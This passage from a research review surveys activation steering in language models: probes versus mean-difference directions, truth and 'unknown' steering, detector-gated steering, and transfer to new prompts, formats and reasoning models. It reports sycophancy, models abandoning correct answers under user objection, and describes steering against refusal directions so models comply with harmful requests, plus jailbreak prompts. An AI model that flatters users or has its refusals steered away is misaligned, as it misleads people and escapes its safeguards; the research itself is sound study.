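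To compare directions fairly, they adjusted the steering strength until each direction had the same side effect on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They measured it as

K = average of Σ p₀ log(p₀/p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of each possible next token without and with steering. K is zero when steering leaves the predictions unchanged.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, with true and false answers from TruthfulQA and positive and negative Yelp reviews. In all six combinations of model and property, probing worked best when λ was close to the average within-class variance, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference.

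For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker measured how much steering raised the log-probability of a true answer relative to the most probable false one. When side effects were equal, steering along the direction that was best or nearly best for probing had 21% of the effect of steering along the mean difference in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. Steering along the mean difference multiplied the true answer's relative probability by about 1.4 to 1.8, which may not be enough to change the model's answer.

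Much of the pattern can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the answer. A direction's effect should then equal its cosine with the mean difference times the strength that the side-effect limit allows. The near-optimal probes had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and within the limit they could be applied only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly as the mean difference. This calculation reproduced the shape of the steering curve in every case, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, although it underestimated the probe's effect in Gemma.

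The researchers repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the best directions for steering were nearer the mean difference than the best directions for probing. The exception was an early layer of Llama where steering toward truth had almost no effect. In four of the 59, the best ranges for steering and probing overlapped. The 60 results are not independent, because neighbouring layers of the same model hold similar activations.

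The count also does not show that the mean difference was usually the best steering direction. For sentiment, a direction between the two ends steered 27% to 56% more strongly. Much of that gain came from building the directions on longer texts than the steering prompts. When the texts matched the prompts, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, the researchers matched the texts by removing an instruction from Gemma's steering prompt. The mean difference then lost about two-thirds of its effect, and the near-optimal probe steered 30% more strongly than it did.

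The best layer for reading truth can be a poor one for steering. In Llama, the best probe's AUROC was 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28, but the mean difference's effect on the answer margin fell from 0.455 to 0.011. In Qwen and Gemma, steering also lost most of its effect in late layers, while truth remained easy to read. The side-effect limit differed between layers, so the effect sizes are not exactly comparable, but this difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

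An experiment on mathematical reasoning gave a different result. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3 1.7B solved 74.8% of the problems in MATH500 when steered with Fisher discriminants and 72.6% when steered with mean differences, a difference of 11 problems. The paper did not compare the directions at a fixed side effect. Its method also uses the direction to decide how strongly to steer each activation, and with mean differences it pushed correct reasoning 39% as hard as incorrect reasoning. If mean differences replaced the discriminants in both roles, the discriminants may have helped by setting the steering strength better, even if they were no better as directions to steer along.

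### Readable errors and a general truth direction

Steering fails to correct some errors that a probe detects reliably. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that none of 29 configurations of five linear steering methods improved accuracy on one such class of medical errors. Ten alternative prompts did not help either, so the model may have lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. However, a small trained nonlinear intervention raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, which suggests that at least a few of the errors were correctable.

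*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which vectors make a model carry out a task even though passing the activation through the model's output layer does not reveal the answer. Using the output layer is a weaker way to read an activation than training a probe on it, and a small nonlinear probe could recover the answer in five of ten such cases.

A truth direction that works across many datasets might seem the best candidate for steering, but Ying and colleagues found that their general direction made answers slightly worse. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified. They paired each correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, taken from a different question, and measured

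log P(a⁺ | question) − log P(a⁻ | question)

Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the correct answer's relative probability by about 1.05. Steering along the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which multiplies that relative probability by about 0.93.

Both effects were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal when it favoured the wrong one. The helpful directions made the wrong answer less probable without changing the probability of the correct one. They therefore reinforced answers the model already preferred and showed no sign of recovering forgotten facts.

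Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did worse because it also reflects sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy reduced the difference even more, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the general direction may combine several specific ones, and the model may not use the combination. But all of these directions came from trained probes, which may partly explain why the general one steered badly. The experiment does not show what a mean difference built from all the datasets would do.

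### Truth steering and user pressure

A model can give more correct answers and still abandon them as readily when a user objects. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, tested this in January 2026 by asking TruthfulQA questions and then replying with doubts such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Their sycophancy rate is

number of correct answers that become incorrect / number of correct first answers

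In Gemma 3 4B, steering along the truth direction from inference-time intervention raised accuracy before and after the user's objection but barely changed the sycophancy rate.

The two results are compatible because the sycophancy rate counts only answers that started out correct. If steering raises the number of correct first answers from 50 to 60 and the model abandons 40% of them in both cases, it keeps 36 instead of 30, so accuracy after the objection improves. A system prompt that told Gemma to stay truthful and not to agree blindly with the user also raised first-answer accuracy, from 52.4% to 62.8%, but the sycophancy rate stayed at 40.7%.

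Genadi and colleagues also trained probes to recognise when a model was giving way, and steered against those directions.

| Intervention | Sycophancy rate, Gemma 3 4B | Sycophancy rate, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Probe on a layer's full activation | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe on feed-forward output | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probes on selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
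| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

The best probe on Gemma's full activations was 99.6% accurate, yet steering along such a probe did not reduce sycophancy. In Llama, it reduced sycophancy no more than a random direction did. Steering selected attention heads reduced sycophancy much more and hardly changed accuracy on the first answer. These heads attended particularly to the user's objection and to the apology that often follows it. Some steered replies still apologised but then gave the correct answer again.

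Within attention heads, the probes for truth and sycophancy had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, and they shared about a third of their 32 most accurate heads. The different steering effects are better evidence for separate mechanisms than this low similarity, although the direct comparison covers only one small model. The steering effects also fit Ying and colleagues' finding that truth probes in chat models detect sycophantic lying poorly.

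### From TruthfulQA to other factual questions

A direction built from the misconceptions in TruthfulQA might not help with ordinary factual questions. In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested this without building new directions, using real Google searches from Natural Questions and questions written by trivia enthusiasts from TriviaQA. They gave both datasets to Llama 2 7B Chat as multiple-choice tests. The score is the correct answers' share of the total probability the model gives to the listed answers.

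| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.54 | 61.22 |
| Inference-time intervention | 56.50 | 66.49 |
| Steering when a detector fires | 59.25 | 67.55 |

The ordinary intervention accounts for most of the gain on both datasets. This is useful evidence that the TruthfulQA directions capture more than a particular set of misconceptions. Cheng, Gan and colleagues conclude that the directions represent general features of real-world truth, but two datasets in one format and one model cannot establish that. The comparison also lacks a random-direction control.

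One of the main drawbacks of truth steering is that the model can give fewer informative answers, which multiple-choice tests don't measure because the model cannot decline to answer. When Llama wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA, inference-time intervention raised the share of truthful answers from 66.8% to 94.5% but reduced the share of informative ones from 99.5% to 80.6%. A similar loss on Natural Questions or TriviaQA would not appear in the multiple-choice scores. Those datasets also supply only correct answers, so someone has to add the wrong options, and a direction could then raise the score by favouring the style of the real answers over that of the invented ones. Scoring open-ended answers as correct, incorrect or absent would be a better test.

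### Steering toward "unknown"

Sadeghi and Becker ran a test of this kind on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a dataset of short factual questions about people, films, books and places. The prompt allowed the model to say "I don't know". For each question they took the model's most probable answer and five random samples. They then separated three kinds of error:

- An error with a reachable answer is one where at least one of the samples was correct.
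- An uncertain error is one where no sample was correct and at most two repeated the original wrong answer.
- A confident error is one where no sample was correct and at least four repeated the original wrong answer.

The "unknown" direction is the average activation for questions the model never answered correctly minus the average for questions it answered correctly at least once. Both averages use activations from the end of the prompt, before the model answered. The model already abstained on 68% to 92% of the questions it never answered correctly, so the direction may represent a readiness to abstain more than a lack of knowledge.

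The table gives the change in abstention, in percentage points, at the same small side effect on neutral text.

| Questions and direction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, "unknown" direction | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors, "unknown" direction | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers, "unknown" direction | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |

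The "unknown" direction turned many uncertain errors into abstentions, but nearly all confident errors remained. A random direction also affected uncertain errors more than confident ones, especially at higher strengths, so uncertain answers seem to change under almost any steering. For the same side effect, the "unknown" direction produces more abstentions than a random one.

The value of steering also depends on how many correct answers a model loses. In Llama, steering removed about 90 errors, both uncertain and confident, but also replaced 63 correct answers with abstentions. It removed about 40 errors and 14 correct answers in Qwen, and about 70 errors and 5 correct answers in Gemma. Gemma had the smallest gain in percentage points, but steering removed by far the most errors there for each correct answer lost.

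Steering rarely corrected an error even when the model could reach the right answer. It corrected 11% of these errors in Llama, 3% in Qwen and 3% in Gemma, while a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The three models had only 71, 33 and 35 such questions, so 3% is a single question. Sadeghi and Becker interpret the corrections as small shifts between nearly tied answers, and the random-direction results support this interpretation.

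Confident errors are a problem for other methods too. A signal that tracks how committed a model is to an answer cannot identify mistakes the model is strongly committed to. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), for example, uses a model's own confidence to teach it when to abstain. In its tests, 36% of all items were wrong answers that the model gave too confidently for the method to flag.

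Steering with vectors built from a model's confidence also changes how often it abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) contrasts trials where the model is much more confident in its best answer than in abstaining with trials where the margin is small. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) separates the confidence a model states from a signal based on the probability of its answer. In Gemma 4, the vectors for these two signals had cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.48. After the researchers removed the overlap between the vectors, steering toward low stated confidence still increased abstention. Steering toward high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model already seldom abstained.

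*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) reports that a published steering vector raised abstention from 132 to 316 of 400 questions. It turned 197 answers into abstentions and 13 abstentions into answers, with similar increases in abstention for four kinds of entity, such as songs and films. These counts do not distinguish wrong answers avoided from correct answers lost, so high abstention is not evidence that a model has detected its errors. The paper also separates whether steering works from whether the unsteered model uses the same feature when it abstains.

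### Steering only when a detector fires

If steering reduces the number of correct answers, a detector could limit it to cases that are likely to go wrong. *Dr. No* (2026), which studies abstention in models that process images and text, warns that constant steering may create a general bias toward refusal. Its gated version of steering is stronger when features associated with abstention are active and weaker when they are weak.

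Sadeghi and Becker tested two gates on PopQA. The first used a probe at the end of the prompt, and the second used entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of an answer. Each cell gives the percentage-point rise in abstention on uncertain errors, followed by the rise on correct answers.

| Model | Always steer | Steer when the probe fires | Steer when entropy is high |
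|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 / 7.5 | 28.9 / 2.5 | 40.0 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30.1 / 3.0 | 25.2 / 0.8 | 22.8 / 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.3 / 0.8 | 17.4 / 0.6 | 18.0 / 0.6 |

Weaker constant steering would also protect correct answers, so the researchers compared the probe gate with constant steering set to lose the same number of correct answers. The gate increased abstentions on uncertain errors more in all three models: 29 points versus 25 in Llama, 25 versus 12 in Qwen, and 17 versus 15 in Gemma. Gating on entropy worked about as well as the probe overall, so a useful gate does not necessarily need access to a model's activations. Neither gate solves the problem of confident errors, which the probe flagged 21 to 32 percentage points less often than uncertain ones.

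A detector can also monitor the answer as the model writes it. Cheng, Gan and colleagues read the activations of 24 attention heads after each token. If the estimated probability of a false answer exceeds a threshold, their method goes back ten tokens and resumes with steering. On open-ended TruthfulQA answers, the method had a combined truth and informativeness score of 80.6%, compared with 76.1% for constant steering and 66.5% for no steering.

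Going back to before the false claim was essential. When steering began only after the detector fired, the claim was already partly written, and the score fell to 62.1%, below the unsteered model. Deciding whether to steer from the question alone gave 72.6%, which makes sense because the same question can receive a true or a false answer. Matching the steering strength to the detector's probability was less important, since a fixed strength after detection scored slightly higher, at 82.1%.

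The same paper also compares the trained probe with a version that steers using mean differences and bases its detector on the two group averages. The mean-difference version raised the open-ended score to 83.9% but scored lower than the probe on multiple choice (64.3 against 66.6). Multiple choice may favour the probe for a reason unrelated to steering. If the detector runs on each option as the model scores it, it can trigger steering only on options it classifies as false, so its classification directly affects the result. This possibility also makes the extra gain from detection on Natural Questions and TriviaQA harder to interpret than the gain from constant steering.

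On mathematical reasoning, gating mainly saved computation. Wang, Wang and colleagues steered only sentences with high average entropy. Steering every sentence gave similar accuracy (75.2% against 74.8% on MATH500), but the gate reduced generated tokens by about 56%.

### Choosing a direction for each input

A detector decides when to steer, but the best direction may also depend on the input. A single mean difference averages over different topics and kinds of answer, such as firm statements, careful qualifications and refusals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, replace it with a small set of directions, as follows:

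1. For each selected attention head, divide the activations for true answers into two to six clusters, and do the same for false answers.
2. Pair each false cluster with a true one so that the resulting directions agree as closely as possible.
3. While the model writes, choose the direction that best aligns with the current activation, or the one attached to the nearest cluster.

The first way of choosing a direction improved the combined TruthfulQA score in all six models tested. In Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 56.7% to 78.5%, while inference-time intervention lowered it to 50.9%. The researchers attribute that drop to more refusals such as "I have no comment", but their own figures show that refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers with the intervention. Uninformative answers rose from 37.0% to 45.1%, so the intervention must have made other replies less informative. The input-dependent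 method reduced refusals to 8.1% and uninformative answers to 15.2%.

Pairing the clusters in advance also helped. Every model scored lower when the method instead chose the nearest true and false clusters separately for each input. Small clusters can reflect accidents of the sample, and requiring the directions to agree probably limits the resulting error.

The evidence that a direction must depend on the input is weaker than the average improvement suggests. *IDEEA* reports an average relative gain of 34.2% for its input-dependent method and 17.4% for the best fixed method, which edits activations with two projections instead of adding a vector. But more than half of the larger gain comes from Gemma 2 2B, where the unsteered score was only 27.9%. Without that model, the averages would be about 20% for the input-dependent method and 21% for the fixed one. In Llama 2 7B, the fixed method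 reached 87.3% and left even fewer uninformative answers. In these tests, choosing a direction for each input clearly improves on a single mean difference, but a better fixed intervention can sometimes do as well.

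## Transfer to new prompts, formats and reasoning models

A claim that a steering direction works can mean that it has the intended effect on average, on every input, or on inputs unlike the examples used to find it. Suppose steering shifts a model towards the target answer by 3, 3, −1 and −1 units on four test questions. The average shift is +1, but steering moves the model away from the target answer on two of the questions. The average also does not predict whether the direction will still work when a user adds an instruction, asks for a paragraph instead of a multiple-choice letter, or switches to a model that reasons before it answers.

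### Reliability across 40 datasets

Tan and colleagues tested all three claims in 2024, and later studies build on their measurements. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets of two-option questions. Most of the datasets came from a collection written by a language model, with 1,000 questions on each of more than 100 opinions, personality traits and attitudes. One of the 40 was TruthfulQA, but none covered refusal of harmful requests. The researchers used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing. Their main models were Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

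For each question, the researchers took the logits, which are the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and calculated

m = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer)

They measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the steerability. For example, if m rises from −3 to −1 as the strength goes from −1 to 1, the slope is 1. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour.

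Individual questions in every dataset had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In datasets with a high median slope, most questions clustered around that median. Datasets with a low median often had two clusters, and in some, such as a dataset about preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones, one cluster was negative. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way. The best layer was the same for the worst datasets as for the others, so a poor choice of layer does not explain this.

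Part of the variation came from the answer format. Depending on the dataset, a vector could work much better when the target answer was A than when it was B, or the reverse. Datasets with yes-or-no answers had a similar bias, more often in favour of "Yes". These biases appeared even though the researchers had balanced the answer labels across the pairs.

Such a bias can reverse a vector's effect on half of the inputs. Suppose a vector raises m by 1 through the intended behaviour, and also raises the logit of A relative to B by 1.5. Then m rises by 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 on questions where A is the target and changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 where B is the target, though the average change is still +1. Balanced pairs cancel the letter's effect only if the two kinds of pair contribute equal and opposite amounts. Even then, later layers may respond differently to the same vector depending on how the options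 are arranged. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter does not help either, because it changes the starting value of m but not the slope.

In some datasets, these format biases explained a large part of the variation between inputs. In others, most of it remained unexplained.

### Changed system and user prompts

To test transfer, Tan and colleagues added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the user's question. For a dataset about whether a model believes that humans are watching it, one sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans." They then applied a vector built under one prompt to questions asked under another. In the hardest cases, they built the vector with a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and tested it with a user instruction that discouraged the behaviour, or vice versa.

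Vectors that worked well under the original prompt mostly worked under the new ones. The rank correlation between steerability in the two settings was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. However, steerability was lower on average under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen, and some vectors transferred poorly. Rank correlation doesn't capture the average drop, since it would be perfect even if every vector's steerability halved.

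The researchers also compared each transferred vector with one built under the new prompt:

relative steerability = slope of the transferred vector / slope of the vector built for the new prompt

This ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved more differently under the two prompts. The correlations were weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen), but they suggest a practical problem, because people often want to steer a model when it does not already behave as they wish.

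These changes are also mild. The questions, the two options and the single-letter answer stayed the same, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary conversation.

### Which vectors will be reliable

Braun looked for properties of the contrast pairs that predict reliability, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. The first property is how closely the differences within individual pairs agree in direction. For example, the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the mean (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with that mean. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same mean, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it, because most of each difference cancels.

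A typical pair difference was about twice as long as the mean difference in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest. If all differences in a dataset have similar lengths, their average cosine with the mean difference is about 0.5 in the easiest datasets and below 0.25 in the hardest.

The second predictor, d′, measures how well the two sides of the contrast separate along the mean difference. Like s in the AUROC formula for probes, it is the gap between the two sides' average scores divided by the typical spread within each side.

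Both predictors correlated with a larger average effect and with fewer inputs moving the wrong way. Between 3% and 50% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the dataset. Using more pairs would not solve the problem, because the vectors for most datasets hardly changed beyond 150 pairs.

Another of Braun's experiments suggests that agreement between pairs does not alone make steering reliable. He built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. These additions made the pair differences agree much more closely, probably in part because every pair in a dataset contained the same added text. But no kind of prompt steered consistently better than the rest, and each kind moved between 29% and 43% of inputs the wrong way. Agreement therefore helps to compare datasets that share a format, but raising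 it by rewriting the prompts did not make steering more reliable. All the tests used the original question format, which may have favoured vectors built in that format.

Vectors from different kinds of prompt also had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, although they tended to succeed on the same datasets. Their effects on individual questions often did not match, and some were negatively correlated. So two vectors for the same behaviour can have the same average effect while helping with different inputs.

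*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes another predictor, based on how directly a model's output layer can decode a concept from the activations. Its rank correlation with the effect of steering ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. Because it measures the link between an activation and the next word, it may be less useful for behaviours that develop over a whole reply.

### Steering that follows the answer letter

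In multiple-choice tests, a steering vector can appear to control a behaviour when it mainly controls which letter the model picks. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. They then changed what the letters meant while keeping each vector fixed. A vector built to favour "expected" should now favour whichever letter stands for "expected" if it acts on the meaning, but should still favour C if it acts on the letter.

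The table gives the average shift in four models, measured as the change in the target's log-probability relative to its alternative. The researchers subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length from these figures.

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
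| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Under every new assignment of letters to labels, the vectors' effect depended more on the old letters than on the labels' meaning. In the last two rows, where no label kept its letter, the vectors pushed the models slightly away from the intended answer.

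Gao and colleagues traced the letter effect to a small part of each vector, the part that most directly affects the choice between letters. It made up 15% of the vector's squared length but produced 96% of the effect, while the rest of the vector produced 1%. Removing that part did not make the vectors follow the meaning any better. The letter effect almost vanished when the researchers took activations from the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared. The original vectors had come from the position just before the answer, where the activation can already encode the letter that comes next.

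This is a severe test, because each label had the same letter in every example used to build the vectors. Randomising the letters, as Tan and colleagues did, should remove much of the problem, but their results show that some remains. The effect also varied between tasks, with letters dominating on average in questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and meaning dominating in judgements of actions as bad, acceptable or good.

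### From multiple choice to free text

Steering can raise a multiple-choice score without changing any answer. If m goes from −4 to −2, the target's share of the probability rises from about 2% to 12%, which counts as a strong effect, but the other option is still more likely. A choice between two options also excludes responses that a model can give in free text, such as qualifying a claim or answering only part of a question. A free-text reply depends on hundreds of successive choices, each made under steering and influenced by the text so far.

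Tan and colleagues defended their use of multiple choice by citing earlier work in which multiple-choice and open-ended results generally agreed. More recent comparisons have had mixed results. Raj chose each vector's layer and strength using one set of questions, then tested the vectors with the same settings on new questions in the same format. The target answer's probability rose by an average of 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second. He then tested vectors for three of the behaviours in four models, using 24 open-ended prompts for each behaviour. A language model rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, without being told which replies were steered.

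| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal did not increase refusal, and hallucination ratings rose whether Raj steered towards or away from hallucination. But the same hallucination vectors had the intended effect in seven of eight tests on two-option TruthfulQA questions. They seem to have transferred better to new subject matter than to a new format.

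Gao and colleagues also tested published contrastive activation addition vectors on open-ended prompts, in Llama 2 7B and 13B. Adding the refusal vector greatly increased the multiple-choice score but did not increase refusal in free text (−0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector did not increase the multiple-choice score but increased sycophancy in free text by 1.11 points. The hallucination vector increased hallucination in both formats, by 1.60 points in free text, which conflicts with Raj's result. The studies used different models, steering strengths and rating scales, any of which could explain the conflict. Gao and colleagues checked their ratings against human judgements of 180 replies and found close agreement, while Raj made no such check.

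The two studies agree on refusal, but their vectors came from contrasts between lettered answers, and not every refusal direction fails as theirs did. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless requests, and the resulting directions did cause refusals in free text. Son and colleagues used directions based on refused requests, and also made models refuse prompts they normally accept. The effect was large in Llama models, moderate in Qwen and smaller in Gemma. A refusal direction may therefore transfer better to free text when it comes from requests the model is about to refuse than when it comes from an answer letter the model did not choose.

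A wider test found little transfer. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 8B and 70B with vectors for nine targets, including personality traits, political bias and power seeking. The vectors worked on held-out questions from the original datasets. The researchers then wrote 540 new questions that resemble what users might ask. Half were open-ended, and half described two choices in words and asked the model to pick one. Steering made no clear difference on either half, apart from a possible faint effect at low strengths.

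The main results average over all nine targets, which could hide a few that transferred well. The researchers also scored each reply by multiplying its behaviour rating by its coherence rating. If steering raises the behaviour rating from 5 to 6 but lowers the coherence rating from 9 to 7.5, the score stays at 45 even though the behaviour has changed. So the study gives good reason to doubt that these vectors are useful in practice, but weaker evidence that they had no influence on behaviour.

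*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reports that the mean difference was the best method for most datasets in free text, much as it was in multiple choice. The researchers built new vectors for the free-text test, from questions followed by full answers without options. The result therefore shows that the ranking of methods is similar in both formats, but not whether a vector built in one format works in the other.

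Broken text is another source of error. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), which uses d′ to choose layers for steering, warns that strong steering often produces nonsense and that a rating model may score this as hallucination. Raj discarded 12 of his 288 sets of replies because at least one reply in each never ended, a failure that a multiple-choice test would have missed. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1, seven with steering away from refusal and five with steering towards hallucination.

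### Refusal in a model that reasons first

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their answer, and its content can affect whether they refuse. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. They took 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and measured how steering against a refusal direction affected its refusals.

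Steering changed fewer than half of the refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place, but had a much larger effect when the reasoning could change too. Part of the effect remained after steering stopped if the model kept the reasoning it had written under steering. Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal in this model depends on both the activations and the written reasoning. A direction that accounts for most refusals in an ordinary chat model may therefore account for fewer in a reasoning model, where earlier text can bring back the refusal.

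The design limits what can be concluded from these results. The experiment used one small model that refused every test request before steering, so any disturbance could only lower the refusal rate, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions. Steering had more effect when the model did not reason at all, which the researchers take as evidence that reasoning counteracts steering. But they do not report how often the unsteered model refuses without reasoning, so some of the difference may come from the missing reasoning alone. The reasoning written under steering tended to leave out ethical objections, but nobody has tested whether those objections cause the refusals.

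Refusals in such models are also harder to count. In a set of 50 hand-labelled replies, a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" found only 36% of the refusals, while a separate safety model found 84%.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a partial replication of a refusal-steering result in four more models, counting refusals by their opening words. Steering made a Gemma model refuse about 34% of prompts designed to get around its safeguards. It made GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, refuse 53%, but that model's outputs in the check on harmless prompts were too poor to use.

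Steering has transferred better for other properties of written reasoning. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steers models to acknowledge cues in the prompt that may have influenced their answers. Vectors built on any of the paper's datasets worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. How well a vector transferred depended on how steerable the new setting was, not on how well the vector worked in its original setting. Similarity between the vectors' directions did not reliably predict transfer either. In Gemma 3 12B, one vector transferred without aligning with the others, and in Qwen3.5 9B the vectors aligned moderately but had no effect.

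### Strengthening refusal of reworded requests

Steering can also be used to make a model keep refusing harmful requests after they are rephrased. In *Always Refuse*, Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter chat model with prompts written to evade its safeguards. They report that steering improved the refusal rate by about 52% and reduced the attack success rate by about 40%, but it is unclear from the abstract whether these are percentage points or relative changes. They also write in the abstract that the method avoids refusing harmless queries, but give no rate for such refusals there.

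That rate can decide whether the method is worth using. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and steering raises refusals from 40% to 90% on the harmful requests and from 2% to 5% on the harmless ones. The model then refuses 50 more harmful requests and 297 more harmless ones. *AlphaSteer* tries to avoid this problem by restricting refusal steering to malicious prompts. According to its abstract, adding a refusal direction indiscriminately leads to over-refusal and worse performance on harmless prompts.

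### Tests for a claim of transfer

Gao and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the claim. A random control is enough to show that a vector changes a score, but a claim about what a model writes needs free-text results. Researchers should also fix the layer and strength before testing transfer, as Raj did, because choosing them again on the new data would partly fit the vector to that data.

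Evaluations should report results for individual inputs as well as the average. The simplest figure to report is the share of inputs that steering moves in the wrong direction. Multiple-choice evaluations should give this share separately for each answer letter. Reassigning the letters while keeping the same vector then tests whether the effect follows the meaning of the answers or their letters.

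For free text, behaviour and coherence should be rated separately, and people should check a sample. The tests should also include tasks that weren't used to set the steering strength. Raj allowed only strengths that kept estimated losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a limit. With a limit of three percentage points, the steered models still lost about 10 points on average on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although most of the individual losses were too uncertain to establish on their own.

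Over-refusal needs its own test set of harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues looked for the smallest steering strength that made a model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones below a chosen limit. Results for new prompts should give both rates at that same strength, since over-refusal can increase even when the gain on harmful prompts carries over. The harmless prompts should also resemble real use. *Steering to Say No* (2026) teaches models that handle images to decline questions outside a chosen subject, and uses human raters and a language model to measure wrongful refusals of questions within that subject.

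Raj compared the real steering vectors with three controls. The first was a random direction of equal length, which measures how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. The other two were stricter. In one, he randomly swapped the two sides of the contrast pairs before computing the vector. In the other, he scaled random directions until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. On multiple-choice questions, all three controls had average effects close to zero, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors. A similar comparison in free text would help explain why steering hallucination in either direction raised the hallucination rating.

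The last comparison is between a vector and a plain instruction. Tan and colleagues used sentences such as "You always respond truthfully" to change the setting in which they tested a vector, but such sentences could also be tested as an alternative to the vector. Anand and colleagues steered models to follow a supplied passage and found that rewording the prompt worked about as well as steering on single-step questions, but less well on harder ones. If an instruction transfers to new prompts as well as a vector does, with no more over-refusal, the vector offers little practical advantage for controlling the model, though it may still help researchers study it.

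## Transfer across languages and between models

Researchers call steering directions "universal" in at least three senses, and each needs different evidence:

- The same recipe works in every model. Researchers compute a new vector in each one, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal in 13 models.
- One vector works in many languages. A vector computed from English prompts also changes how the same model responds to Thai ones.
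- One vector works in several models. Researchers compute it in one model, convert it and apply it in another.

The same extraction method could work in every model even if no two models represented refusal alike, because it computes a separate vector for each. A vector that works in many languages shows that one model reuses a representation across them. Testing whether different models share a representation requires transferring a vector from one model to another.

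### One vector in many languages

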